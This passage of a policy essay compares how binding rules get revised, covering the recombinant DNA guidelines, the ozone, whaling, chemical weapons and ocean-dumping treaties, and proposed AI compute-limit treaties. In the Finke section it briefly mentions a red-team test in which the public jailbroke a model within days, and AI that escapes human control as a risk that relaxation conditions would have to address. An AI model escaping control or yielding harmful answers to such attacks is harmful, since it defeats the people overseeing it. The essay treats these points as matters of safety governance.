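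Meadows also says that some animals developed tumours even with the weakened bacteria, and that these results never appeared in a major journal. The suggestion of a cover-up seems doubtful, because Israel and colleagues reported the hamster tumours in the *Journal of Virology* in March 1979. However, their paper dealt only with viral DNA, not with bacteria carrying it.

Scientists as well as companies stood to gain from looser rules. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, find that the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists, influenced both the writing of the American guidelines and their later relaxation. In 1974, some Europeans had suspected that the Americans were promoting a pause while keeping an early lead in the technique. EMBO wanted the same rules on both sides of the Atlantic so that its members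 would not fall behind. It also planned its own risk experiment and discussed the design in September 1976.

### The scientists' reply

About three years after the pause, members of the group that had called for it drafted a statement largely withdrawing their warning. They counted more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA, none of which had shown any sign of harm to people or the environment. Where researchers had checked, modified organisms could not compete with their unmodified relatives. There were also growing signs that similar combinations of DNA arise in nature. They now considered their earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted".

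The same draft urged Congress not to pass a law on recombinant DNA. Sounding confident plainly served that goal, which is a reason to check the draft's claims but does not make them false. The agreement about K-12 was the best supported claim, because it came largely from infection specialists, who had less to gain from looser rules than molecular biologists did. The absence of reported harm was weaker evidence, because most of the 250 studies were not designed to detect harm, and a few years of experience under strict safeguards reveals little about rare accidents without them.

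The order of events helps to separate the two explanations:

| Date | Evidence | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| June 1977 | Falmouth workshop on K-12 | |
| September 1977 | | First draft of looser guidelines |
| December 1978 | | First revision issued |
| March 1979 | Polyoma results published | |
| September 1979 | | Committee votes to exempt K-12 |
| January 1980 | | K-12 rules eased further |
| 1980 | Survival study published | |
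| July 1981 | | K-12 exempted |

The polyoma results cannot have prompted the 1977 draft, because the lawsuit was still pending when NIH published it. NIH staff may have known early results before the final version came out in December 1978, but by then the direction of the change was already clear. The timing fits Falmouth much better. Industry had been asking for changes since 1976, while lawsuits and bills in Congress were pushing the other way, so commercial pressure alone doesn't explain why NIH produced a draft when it did.

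Wright's account works better for the later steps. The committee voted for the exemption while important tests remained undone, and NIH granted it after the survival study had produced an unwelcome result. By then K-12 had a long record of apparently harmless use, so the exemption was defensible, but NIH could also have justified waiting. Her comparison with Britain fits this pattern. She attributes stricter British policy in 1976–1978 partly to the trade unionists on its advisory group, and says worries about international competition overcame their reservations after 1978. But both countries had access to the same scientific findings, so we can't tell from the convergence whether competition or the findings mattered more.

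### What the delay cost

Walters estimates that research lost two or three years at most, but he helped run the system and gives no calculation. The output of the period suggests that he was not far off for the field as a whole. Scientists isolated or synthesised the genes for insulin, growth hormone and somatostatin, another hormone, under the restrictions, so research had not stopped.

If Walters is right, much of the loss was avoidable, because a working revision procedure might have brought the first changes about two years earlier without making the original rules weaker. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining that the rules were loosening too slowly. She thought the advisory committee was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

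The guidelines burdened some kinds of research much more than an average for the whole field suggests. In August 1977, Fornell passed on an industry complaint about the rules for Streptomyces, the bacteria that make many antibiotics (Fornell 1977, *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*). Companies could not do the experiments they wanted because these required P4 laboratories, which they said did not exist, and a safety certificate that would take much more development work to obtain. For those researchers the guidelines amounted to a ban, whereas K-12 users at least had a strain that specialists understood well.

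The rules also took up time and resources. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took at least half his working time from 1976 to 1978, while he was running all of NIH. Berg had hardly any time left for research by 1977, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility early in its construction, but the facility soon became obsolete because the rules were relaxed.

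These costs have to be weighed against the protection the rules gave, which is hard to value because the feared accidents never happened. Fredrickson suggests that a fair judgement of Asilomar should ignore that fact, since nobody at the conference could have known it. He would also exclude the enormous benefits the technique later produced. Walters considers the caution prudent given what people knew in 1975.

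### Asilomar fifty years later

New assessments of the conference appeared around its fiftieth anniversary. In *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the conference's main legacy was the idea that scientists could govern themselves and earn public trust by doing so, rather than the particular rules. Hurlbut thinks this idea may have secured the public's acquiescence and protected researchers' autonomy for a while, but has produced distrust in the long run.

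Walters had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2000. He thought raising safety questions before anyone had shown harm made the public more confident that scientists would be honest about later risks. He contrasted this with the reassurances people heard about donated blood early in the AIDS epidemic and about British beef during the mad cow disease outbreak.

The polyoma test partly supports each of them. NIH paid for an experiment that could have embarrassed it, and its researchers published figures that critics could use. But scientists who wanted looser rules chose which bacteria to test, with newspaper coverage in mind. When that transcript surfaced, Meadows took it as proof that the people responsible for public safety were willing to lie. The experts at Falmouth, however, had reached their conclusion about K-12 without the test.

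## Are these two cases typical?

People who argue for revisable rules tend to cite the ozone treaty and the recombinant DNA guidelines because officials revised both and neither case ended badly. That makes them a biased sample. Suppose a hundred treaties had expert panels and only one treaty ever changed its limits. Anyone who studied just that one would conclude that expert panels lead to revision. To test that idea, researchers also have to study the agreements that stayed the same, which few books cover.

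The two cases also differ more than citing them together suggests. The ozone agreement is a treaty with nearly 200 parties, while the DNA guidelines were conditions on research grants that a single official could change.

### What helped the ozone treaty

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, found it astonishing that so few people had written about the treaty's adjustment procedure. Environmental treaties usually either let countries opt out of rules made by a commission or require them to ratify each change. Adjustments allow no opt-out and need no ratification. But DeSombre also called the treaty process "remarkably particular", because several circumstances made success more likely than it would be elsewhere.

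The scientific uncertainty about ozone depletion was easier to resolve than in most comparable problems. The chemicals responsible were mostly man-made and had a limited range of industrial uses, whereas climate change comes from many substances and far more activities. Some of the main producers could profit from selling the replacements. The countries most worried about ozone depletion had also caused most of the damage, so they could start by regulating their own companies.

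National taxes helped too. In 1990 the United States began taxing CFC-11 at $1.37 a pound, and it taxed most other ozone-depleting chemicals in proportion to the damage they did. By 1995 the rate for CFC-11 was $5.35, and the tax had made many of the chemicals about three times as expensive. This narrowed the price gap with substitutes, many of which sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. Some analysts credit the taxes more than the treaty's limits, though DeSombre doubts that the taxes would have existed without the treaty. The high prices also encouraged smuggling, and in some US ports CFCs were the most valuable contraband after narcotics.

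The trouble over methyl bromide, whose makers had no substitute to sell, supports DeSombre's point about producers. But she was too cautious about developing countries. In 2000 she thought they might refuse to stop using CFCs or demand ever larger payments, but they phased out CFCs with help from the Multilateral Fund.

The DNA guidelines had their own advantage because most of the research used a single strain, K-12, and officials could exempt most of the field by settling one question.

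### The record of 371 environmental agreements

In *Checking for Updates*, Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023) recorded every formal change to a much larger sample of 371 binding environmental agreements, which countries concluded between 1945 and 2015 and which each had at least three member states. By the end of 2015, governments had revised 141 of them (38%) at least once, by amending the text or adding a protocol.

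Governments revise some treaties far more often than others. They first revised the 1979 convention on migratory species after six years, then ten more times. They have never revised the 1977 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon, even though new techniques have appeared since.

To explain such differences, Laurens and colleagues used event-history analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. They counted the days from signature to the first revision, and from each revision to the next. The model estimates how much a feature of the treaty multiplies the rate of revision, with other features held constant. A ratio of 2 means that revisions arrive at twice the rate. Treaties still unrevised in 2015 also count, because the model uses the time they had gone without a change.

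| Feature | Estimated effect on the rate of revision |
|---|---|
| None of the original signatories has ratified, compared with all of them | 26 to 42 times |
| The number of countries that joined later nearly triples | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| The treaty has a clause on amendments, protocols or annexes | About 2 times |
| Governments meet regularly under the treaty | 3.4 times for protocols and 4.6 times for amendments, but no clear effect in the combined data |
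| The treaty restricts one more type of activity, such as trade or production | 1.2 to 1.5 times |
| The treaty provides for advisory committees or public participation | No increase |

The first ratio looks enormous because it compares two extremes. If the share of signatories that have not ratified rises by ten percentage points, the rate of revision goes up by roughly 40%. China and India, for example, at first refused to ratify the ozone treaty because it did not guarantee money or technology for developing countries, and the 1990 amendment then created the Multilateral Fund. The parties had learned who was staying out and why, which is different from learning more about the ozone layer.

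The result for regular meetings depends on one unusual treaty, MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. Governments have revised it more often than any other agreement in the sample, yet it has no regular meeting of the type the study counted. When the researchers removed such outliers, regular meetings were associated with more frequent revision.

The study found no sign that the committees in the last row of the table made revision more frequent, which weakens the case for relying on expert panels to keep a treaty up to date. The category includes scientific and technical committees as well as committees of campaigners and businesses. The study suggests that many of these provisions may be badly designed or never put into practice, or that governments' interests outweigh the advice. Because the variable is yes-or-no, it does not distinguish the ozone technology panel, where companies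 needed one another's help to meet a limit, from a committee that hardly meets. Setting up a committee is evidently not enough, but the study does not show that a well-designed one is useless.

Revision clauses are common. About 70% of the agreements have provisions on amendments, and 21% mention further instruments such as protocols and annexes. Governments had revised only 38% of the agreements, so at least three in ten have an amendment clause that governments had never used. In an article for IISD, Laurens lists four kinds of provisions that help treaties adapt: procedures for future changes, monitoring and reporting, permanent institutions, and ways for outsiders to give feedback. More than half of the agreements have the first kind, and the last is the rarest.

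It is hard to say how far the clauses cause revision, because drafters who already expect to change a treaty are more likely to include such a clause. The study also leaves out informal changes. For example, governments have not amended the Inter-American sea turtle convention since signing it in 1996, but they have added to it through many resolutions. The researchers did not try to judge whether the revisions improved the treaties. Governments revise environmental treaties more often than other kinds, so 38% is probably high for treaties in general.

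### When would states want a treaty that ends?

States can give a treaty an end date and negotiate a new treaty when it expires, instead of amending the old one. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, built a mathematical model of when this is worth doing.

In the model, two states sign an agreement that produces a known total gain, *g*. They expect state 1 to receive *m* and state 2 to receive the rest, but the actual split differs from this by an amount *ε*, which they cannot see in advance. Each state's fortunes also vary from year to year for unrelated reasons, which Koremenos calls noise and writes as *u*. Leaving aside what they would have had anyway, their results in any period are:

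- State 1: *m* + *ε* + *u*₁
- State 2: *g* − (*m* + *ε*) + *u*₂

The unexpected part of the split, *ε*, stays the same throughout the agreement, while the noise changes every period. The states see only their total results and have to work out how much is due to the agreement. If a country's economy grows after it joins a research venture, for example, the venture may have helped, or the country may just have had a good harvest.

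States can choose one agreement that lasts two periods, or two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. When they renegotiate, they use what they have learned to bring the split back towards the one they originally expected. Risk-averse states value this because it makes their shares less uncertain. But renegotiating also has drawbacks, so they do it only if the reduction in risk outweighs them.

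It follows that states should want a short agreement more when they are less certain about who will gain, and less when there is more noise, because they will then learn little before it expires. For example, if *ε* and *u* both follow bell curves with the same variance, one period's results remove two-thirds of the variance in the states' estimate of *ε*, but only a third if the noise has four times the variance of *ε*.

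Koremenos notes that renegotiation gets harder as the number of parties grows, and may become impractical. States may then prefer to let an institution adjust the terms, as members of the International Monetary Fund do. This fits the ozone treaty well, since its nearly 200 parties could hardly negotiate a new treaty every few years but can change the dates in the existing one.

Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries that gave up the option of nuclear weapons did not know how this would affect their security or their civil nuclear industries. The early American and Soviet drafts had no end date, but the final treaty ran for 25 years from 1970, after which the parties had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

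The model mostly deals with uncertainty about who benefits from an agreement that is assumed to be worth having, whereas critics of binding limits doubt that the limit is worth having at all. Koremenos notes in a footnote that if the total gain might turn out to be negative, states have another reason to set an end date, because they can decline to renew. This is an argument for expiry by default, where a limit lapses unless the parties renew it.

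But noise is a problem here too, just as even the worldwide decline in ozone was hard to tell from natural variation. If a limit is meant to prevent a rare disaster, a few years without a disaster are weak evidence about whether the limit was needed, so the parties may know little more at the end date than when they signed.

### Whales, nerve agents and ocean fertilisation

Three other regimes show how much depends on who can change a rule and how many of them have to agree.

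| Rule | How the parties can change it | Who has to follow the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on commercial whaling | Three-quarters of the members voting | Every member that does not object in time | Ban still in place in 2026 |
| Lists of chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Recommendation by the executive council, if no party objects within 90 days; otherwise a decision by all the parties | Every party | Nerve agents added in 2019 |
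| Main text of the London Protocol on dumping at sea | Two-thirds vote, then ratification by two-thirds of the parties | Parties that ratify | 2013 amendment not in force |

The whaling convention began in 1946 as an agreement among ten countries that wanted to keep hunting whales without running out of them. By 1982 it had 37 members, many of which had never had much interest in whaling, and environmental groups had influenced opinion. That year the members set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting in 1986. The ban was provisional on paper, because the members also promised to keep it under review using the best scientific advice, to assess its effects by 1990, and to consider other limits.

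The scientists did their part by producing the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that calculates a safe catch from past catches and surveys of whale numbers. It allows a smaller catch when the surveys are less certain, and none from a population below 54% of its original size. The scientists tested it on simulated whale populations to see whether it would still protect them if the data were wrong.

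The member governments of the International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but would not use it until they had agreed on a system of inspection. Those talks reached deadlock in 2006. By then many governments opposed commercial whaling however many whales there were, so a better estimate of a safe catch could not change their minds. The convention's goal was still to manage a hunt, but many members had adopted a different goal. This makes it hard to call the regime adaptive in Parson's sense, which requires an unchanging goal.

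The ban's opponents have kept trying to overturn it. Antigua and Barbuda, which does not hunt whales itself, proposed doing so in 2024 but withdrew the proposal, according to The Tico Times' *Global Whaling Ban Stays in Place After IWC Meeting* (2024). At the same meeting, members voted 37 to 12 for a resolution supporting the ban, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that Antigua and Barbuda tried again with several co-sponsors at a 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia, and withdrew its resolution on the last day. Lifting the ban would take three-quarters of the votes. A 2026 document from the Council of the EU lists 24 EU countries as members, and if they voted together at a meeting of 60 countries, they could block any change.

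The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much easier procedure for updating its lists of chemicals, which determine what countries must declare and let inspectors check. In March 2018, somebody poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to the strictest list. Russia then made its own proposal. The parties adopted both by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020 without ratification.

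These were the first additions to the convention's lists since it came into force in 1997. The parties could have acted sooner, because a Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed the Novichok programme in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in 2008. A quick procedure was available all that time, but governments used it only after a poisoning. The delay mattered less than it might have, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether listed or not, so Novichoks were already illegal as weapons.

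The London Protocol, a 1996 treaty that restricts dumping at sea, has had the opposite problem. In 2013 its parties agreed on an amendment to control marine geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the ocean for purposes such as counteracting climate change. It would apply first to ocean fertilisation, which means adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Countries could permit this only for legitimate scientific research. The amendment therefore leaves room for experiments, which critics say binding limits fail to do.

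But the amendment changes the main text of the treaty, so two-thirds of the parties have to ratify it. The protocol has more than 50 parties, and only about half a dozen had ratified the amendment ten years after the vote. The parties have relied on non-binding decisions instead. In 2008 they had agreed that countries should allow ocean fertilisation only for research, and in 2023 they issued a statement urging caution about four newer techniques. Countries may well follow these statements, but the treaty does not yet oblige them to.

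### How often do US regulators plan to revise their rules?

National agencies don't need to persuade other countries or wait for ratification, so one might expect them to update their rules more often. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that did this on purpose. A programme qualified if it had committed in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and gathered new evidence for that review.

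They found 32 reported initiatives, most of them about health, safety or the environment. More than half failed the first check because they had not gone ahead or did not affect the substance of any rule. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of those reviews had happened. Some of the remaining programmes changed rules without gathering new evidence, while others gathered evidence but changed nothing. The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies on the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

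Only five of the 32 programmes passed. They covered air pollution standards, aircraft safety, the safety of drugs already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The search was informal and relied partly on suggestions from lawyers and officials, so this is not a reliable rate for US regulation as a whole. It does show that promises to review rules often produce no results. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to re-examine existing rules, but only Bush's order left a public record of what the agencies did.

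The programme for common air pollutants is the most developed of the five. Since 1980, the law has required the EPA to review the science behind each standard every five years. EPA staff summarise the research, and an independent committee of scientists checks the summary before policy officials consider whether to change the standard. The agency has often missed its deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued.

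The reviews have still changed a lot. Regulators first measured all airborne particles, then only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5 micrometres, as research showed that small particles were more closely linked to illness. Congress paid for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues think scheduled reviews encourage this sort of research, because nobody has much reason to investigate a decision that looks permanent.

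Even if planned revision works this well, it is rare. Agencies told the researchers that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. They may also worry that frequent changes look weak, or that firms will resist a rule that could soon be softened. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies often prefer a poor rule to one that keeps upsetting their plans, while campaigners fear that companies will outspend them every time a rule is reopened. These explanations are guesses, but they fit the fact that in the most prominent programmes, the push for review came from outside the agency, usually from Congress.

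### Do rules loosen as readily as they tighten?

The direction of change varies with the regime. The parties to the ozone treaty nearly always tightened their limits, while NIH loosened its DNA guidelines. The EPA has tightened some air standards and relaxed others. Laurens and colleagues did not record whether the revisions in their sample tightened or loosened the rules, so there is no overall count for treaties.

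A high voting threshold protects the existing rule against both stricter and looser alternatives. In whaling, the three-quarters requirement has blocked both. Some countries have wanted a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the 1990s, but the proposal narrowly failed in 2024. It fell short again in 2026, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026).

The London Protocol shows the effect of legal form even more clearly. In 2006, its parties allowed countries to store carbon dioxide under the seabed by amending an annex to the treaty. Such an amendment needs no ratification and takes effect after 100 days for every party that does not opt out. The permission was in force by February 2007, while the 2013 restriction on geoengineering, which went through the slower procedure, is still not in force. If the drafters had placed the two subjects differently in the treaty,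 the restriction might have taken effect quickly and the permission might have stalled.

Interests matter too. Many scientists wanted looser DNA rules, but few countries want to hunt whales commercially, and most other members lose nothing by refusing to let them.

Some of those countries got looser rules in other ways. Norway still hunts whales under its objection to the ban. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with its own objection, and resumed whaling in 2006, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). Japan withdrew from the commission in 2019, so it no longer has to follow the ban. Because it also gave up its vote, the remaining members are now even less likely to lift the ban.

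## What would a binding AI limit that revises itself contain?

The ozone, whaling and dumping treaties have very different rules for who can change a limit and how many parties must agree. People who draft AI agreements have made equally varied choices, and most have put more work into setting a limit than into the rules for changing it.

### A threshold that two countries control

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until developers can do so safely. It would limit the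 computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

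Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was still near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training a new model with that much compute would be illegal.

Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a stand-in and set the limit low. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This ten-thousandfold range is strong support for critics who stress how little is known at the start.

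An Executive Council would govern the treaty, initially with the United States and China as its only members. Below it, a technical body would oversee training and could change the thresholds in two ways:

- For an ordinary change, the technical body proposes a new number, and either Council member can veto it.
- If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless both Council members approve it.

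Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but they would have no vote. The ozone treaty, by contrast, requires separate majorities of developing and other countries. Scher and colleagues keep the group of decision-makers small so that it can act quickly.

To inform these decisions, the technical body could test any model trained within the limits and measure how much ability developers were getting from a given amount of computation. These tests would reveal much less about what a model trained with more computation than the ban allows could do. The technical body could also allow exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology. These exceptions make the limits less likely to block discoveries, although the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence.

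An emergency change would almost always tighten the limit, because keeping a limit for another month is unlikely to threaten anyone's security. Ordinary changes could tighten or loosen it. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it makes the treaty harder to weaken under short-term pressure, but the rule also lets either country block a stricter limit.

The treaty would have no end date. In discussing the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project. They think meeting these conditions might take decades. Someone would still have to judge whether the conditions had been met, and under the draft's voting rules either country could refuse to agree that they had.

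### Thresholds that trigger an inspection

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would use a compute threshold to decide which models need close inspection. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would set and revise the threshold, and could add measures other than compute. Models above the threshold would not be banned, but their developers would have to let the institutes test them at intervals during training and convince the institutes that the risk was acceptable. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure that development paused.

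A badly chosen number does less damage under this design. If it is too low, some developers undergo unnecessary audits, but they can still train their models. The design also blocks less discovery, because training continues until a test finds something wrong. But it depends heavily on the tests, and Britain's AI institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

The revision procedure also lacks detail. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to revise the threshold, but their list of provisions includes no timetable and no way to settle a disagreement between, say, the American and Chinese institutes. Some of the proposals they reviewed are more specific. Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, while Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

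### A waiting period

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development but calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He proposes US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models.

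The speed limit would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The law would set the wait at 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026). In Parekh's summary, the pacing rule would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. In effect, this rule sets a condition for relaxing the limit for each new model.

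Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. The company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Satisfactory progress is therefore also a relaxation condition, but Anthropic alone decides whether it has been met.

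A company can lengthen or shorten a voluntary wait whenever it likes. If Congress wrote a wait of 60 or 90 days into a statute, changing the number would take another statute unless Congress gave an agency the power to change it.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the voluntary version almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capability. One 14-day wait per generation would then add up to 12 weeks, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, a more serious delay.

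Officials need to know less to set a waiting period than to set a cap. They have to decide which models count as much stronger, but they don't have to know how much computation is dangerous. The wait also ends by itself, but it guarantees very little because the 90 days run out whether or not anyone has learned anything.

### How a fixed threshold loosens by itself

A fixed compute threshold becomes more permissive over time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as training methods improve.

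Suppose a treaty fixes the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and training efficiency continues to triple each year. After *t* years, a training run at the limit would achieve what would have taken 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP with the starting year's methods. To stop the strongest legal model from getting more capable, the parties would have to lower the limit to 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP.

| Years since the start | What a 10²⁴ run is worth with starting-year methods | Limit that would keep capability constant |
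|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

Within a year, developers could legally match DeepSeek-V3's training run, which the original limit excluded. After five years, a legal run could match one that used 243 times as much compute at the start, even though the treaty's text had not changed. The ozone negotiators did not have this problem, because a tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage whatever year it is made.

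The existing compute limit keeps loosening threefold a year, so a country that vetoes a lower one doesn't preserve the status quo. The timing of reviews also matters. The limit would loosen 27-fold between the three-yearly conferences in Scher and colleagues' draft, threefold between annual meetings, and by about 20% between reviews held every two months.

The limit may still need to rise. The right number depends on how capable a model the parties think they can handle and how much computation it takes to train one. Suppose better safety methods let them accept models that would have taken twice the original computation limit to train in the starting year, while training becomes three times as efficient. The limit should then fall by a third. If safety methods instead let them accept models that would have taken four times the original limit, it should rise by a third. A treaty that lets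 the limit move in only one direction would set it wrongly in one of these cases.

The parties also cannot keep lowering the limit forever. By the fifth year, the limit in the last column would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that the draft lets anyone run together without monitoring, could do that much training in about three days. The regime would then have to police quite ordinary computing. This is one reason Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on training methods. Those restrictions, if they worked, would slow efficiency gains, but they would also block far more discovery than a cap on training does.

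The threefold yearly gain in efficiency is an average, and it may now be too low. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. AI has also begun to speed up AI research, and Constantin notes that Anthropic recently said it had met its own threshold for a dramatic speed-up. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in two years instead of just over four.

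Drafters could write a schedule of falling limits into the treaty, as the ozone negotiators did for CFCs, so that the parties would have to agree only when they wanted to depart from it. The drafters would still have to guess how fast the limit should fall, but a rough guess would probably be more accurate than a fixed limit, which would stay right only if there were no progress.

### What would justify raising the limit?

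Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, addresses the opposite problem of how to decide when a limit can safely rise. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement capping training computation, and that a few less capable countries have not. Meeting a relaxation condition would raise the cap or, in some cases, end the agreement.

Finke first looked for precedents in eight treaty regimes:

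| Regime | Duration | How a party can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) | 15 years, then a 5-year extension | Extraordinary events, with 6 months' notice |
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least about 14 years | 2 years' notice without giving a reason, which ends the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later made indefinite | Extraordinary events, with notice |
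| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, with 12 months' notice, but not during an armed conflict |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, with notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, with 3 months' notice |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | No end date | 1 year's notice, once the agreement is 3 years old |
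| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone | No end date | 1 year's notice, after 4 years |

None of them includes criteria for ending the treaty once it has done its job. They mostly provide for a country that wants to leave early. The parties to the ozone treaty can remove a chemical from its lists, but the treaty does not define when they should. A better precedent may be a small rule in the 1976 DNA guidelines that lowered the containment required for a purified fragment once a researcher had evidence that it was harmless.

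Finke then graded seven approaches against four ranked criteria. The first is accuracy, or whether the condition tracks the real risk even when people try to manipulate it. The second is sovereignty, or how much freedom the condition leaves each country. The third is verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that the parties have met the condition. The last is precedent, or whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully.

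| Approach | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
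| Leaving the conditions for later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, but the reasons behind them are useful. A fixed time limit is easy to check and has plenty of precedent, but developers would know when to have their next big training run ready, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. If lifting the limit depends on an absence of incidents, somebody who wants to keep it could cause one. A few years without incidents would also prove little about the risk of a rare disaster. If lifting the limit depends on a global AI project that has to include a particular country, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

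Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's readiness for AI, gets the highest grade for accuracy but is the hardest to write down. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the agreement, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by the answer. A narrower condition could require a capable model that testers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. In one test Finke describes, people tried for about 3,000 hours, and nobody got harmful answers to all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. An agreement that relied on the first test would have raised its limit too early.

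So Finke recommends imposing the cap first and setting the conditions for relaxing it later. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would work out those conditions and propose them to the parties. They would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society, and AI that escapes human control. In the ozone talks, research came before limits, but Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that order.

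This is a sensible way to handle ignorance at the start, but the plan only provides for raising the cap. Finke acknowledges that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the cap. If efficiency tripled every year, the 243-fold loosening in the worked example would happen before the parties had agreed on any condition. The new organisation would also need the power to lower the cap.

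### If the parties cannot agree

After five years, if the parties reject the proposed conditions, Finke would let them extend the agreement for two more years or end it. The limit therefore expires if they agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. In Scher and colleagues' treaty, by contrast, the limit continues until the United States and China both agree to lift it.

The two defaults favor opposite sides when governments refuse to agree. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to end the limit can reject every condition and then refuse the extension, though Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide if unanimity looks unlikely. Under the other draft, a government that wants to keep the limit can reject every proposal to lift it.

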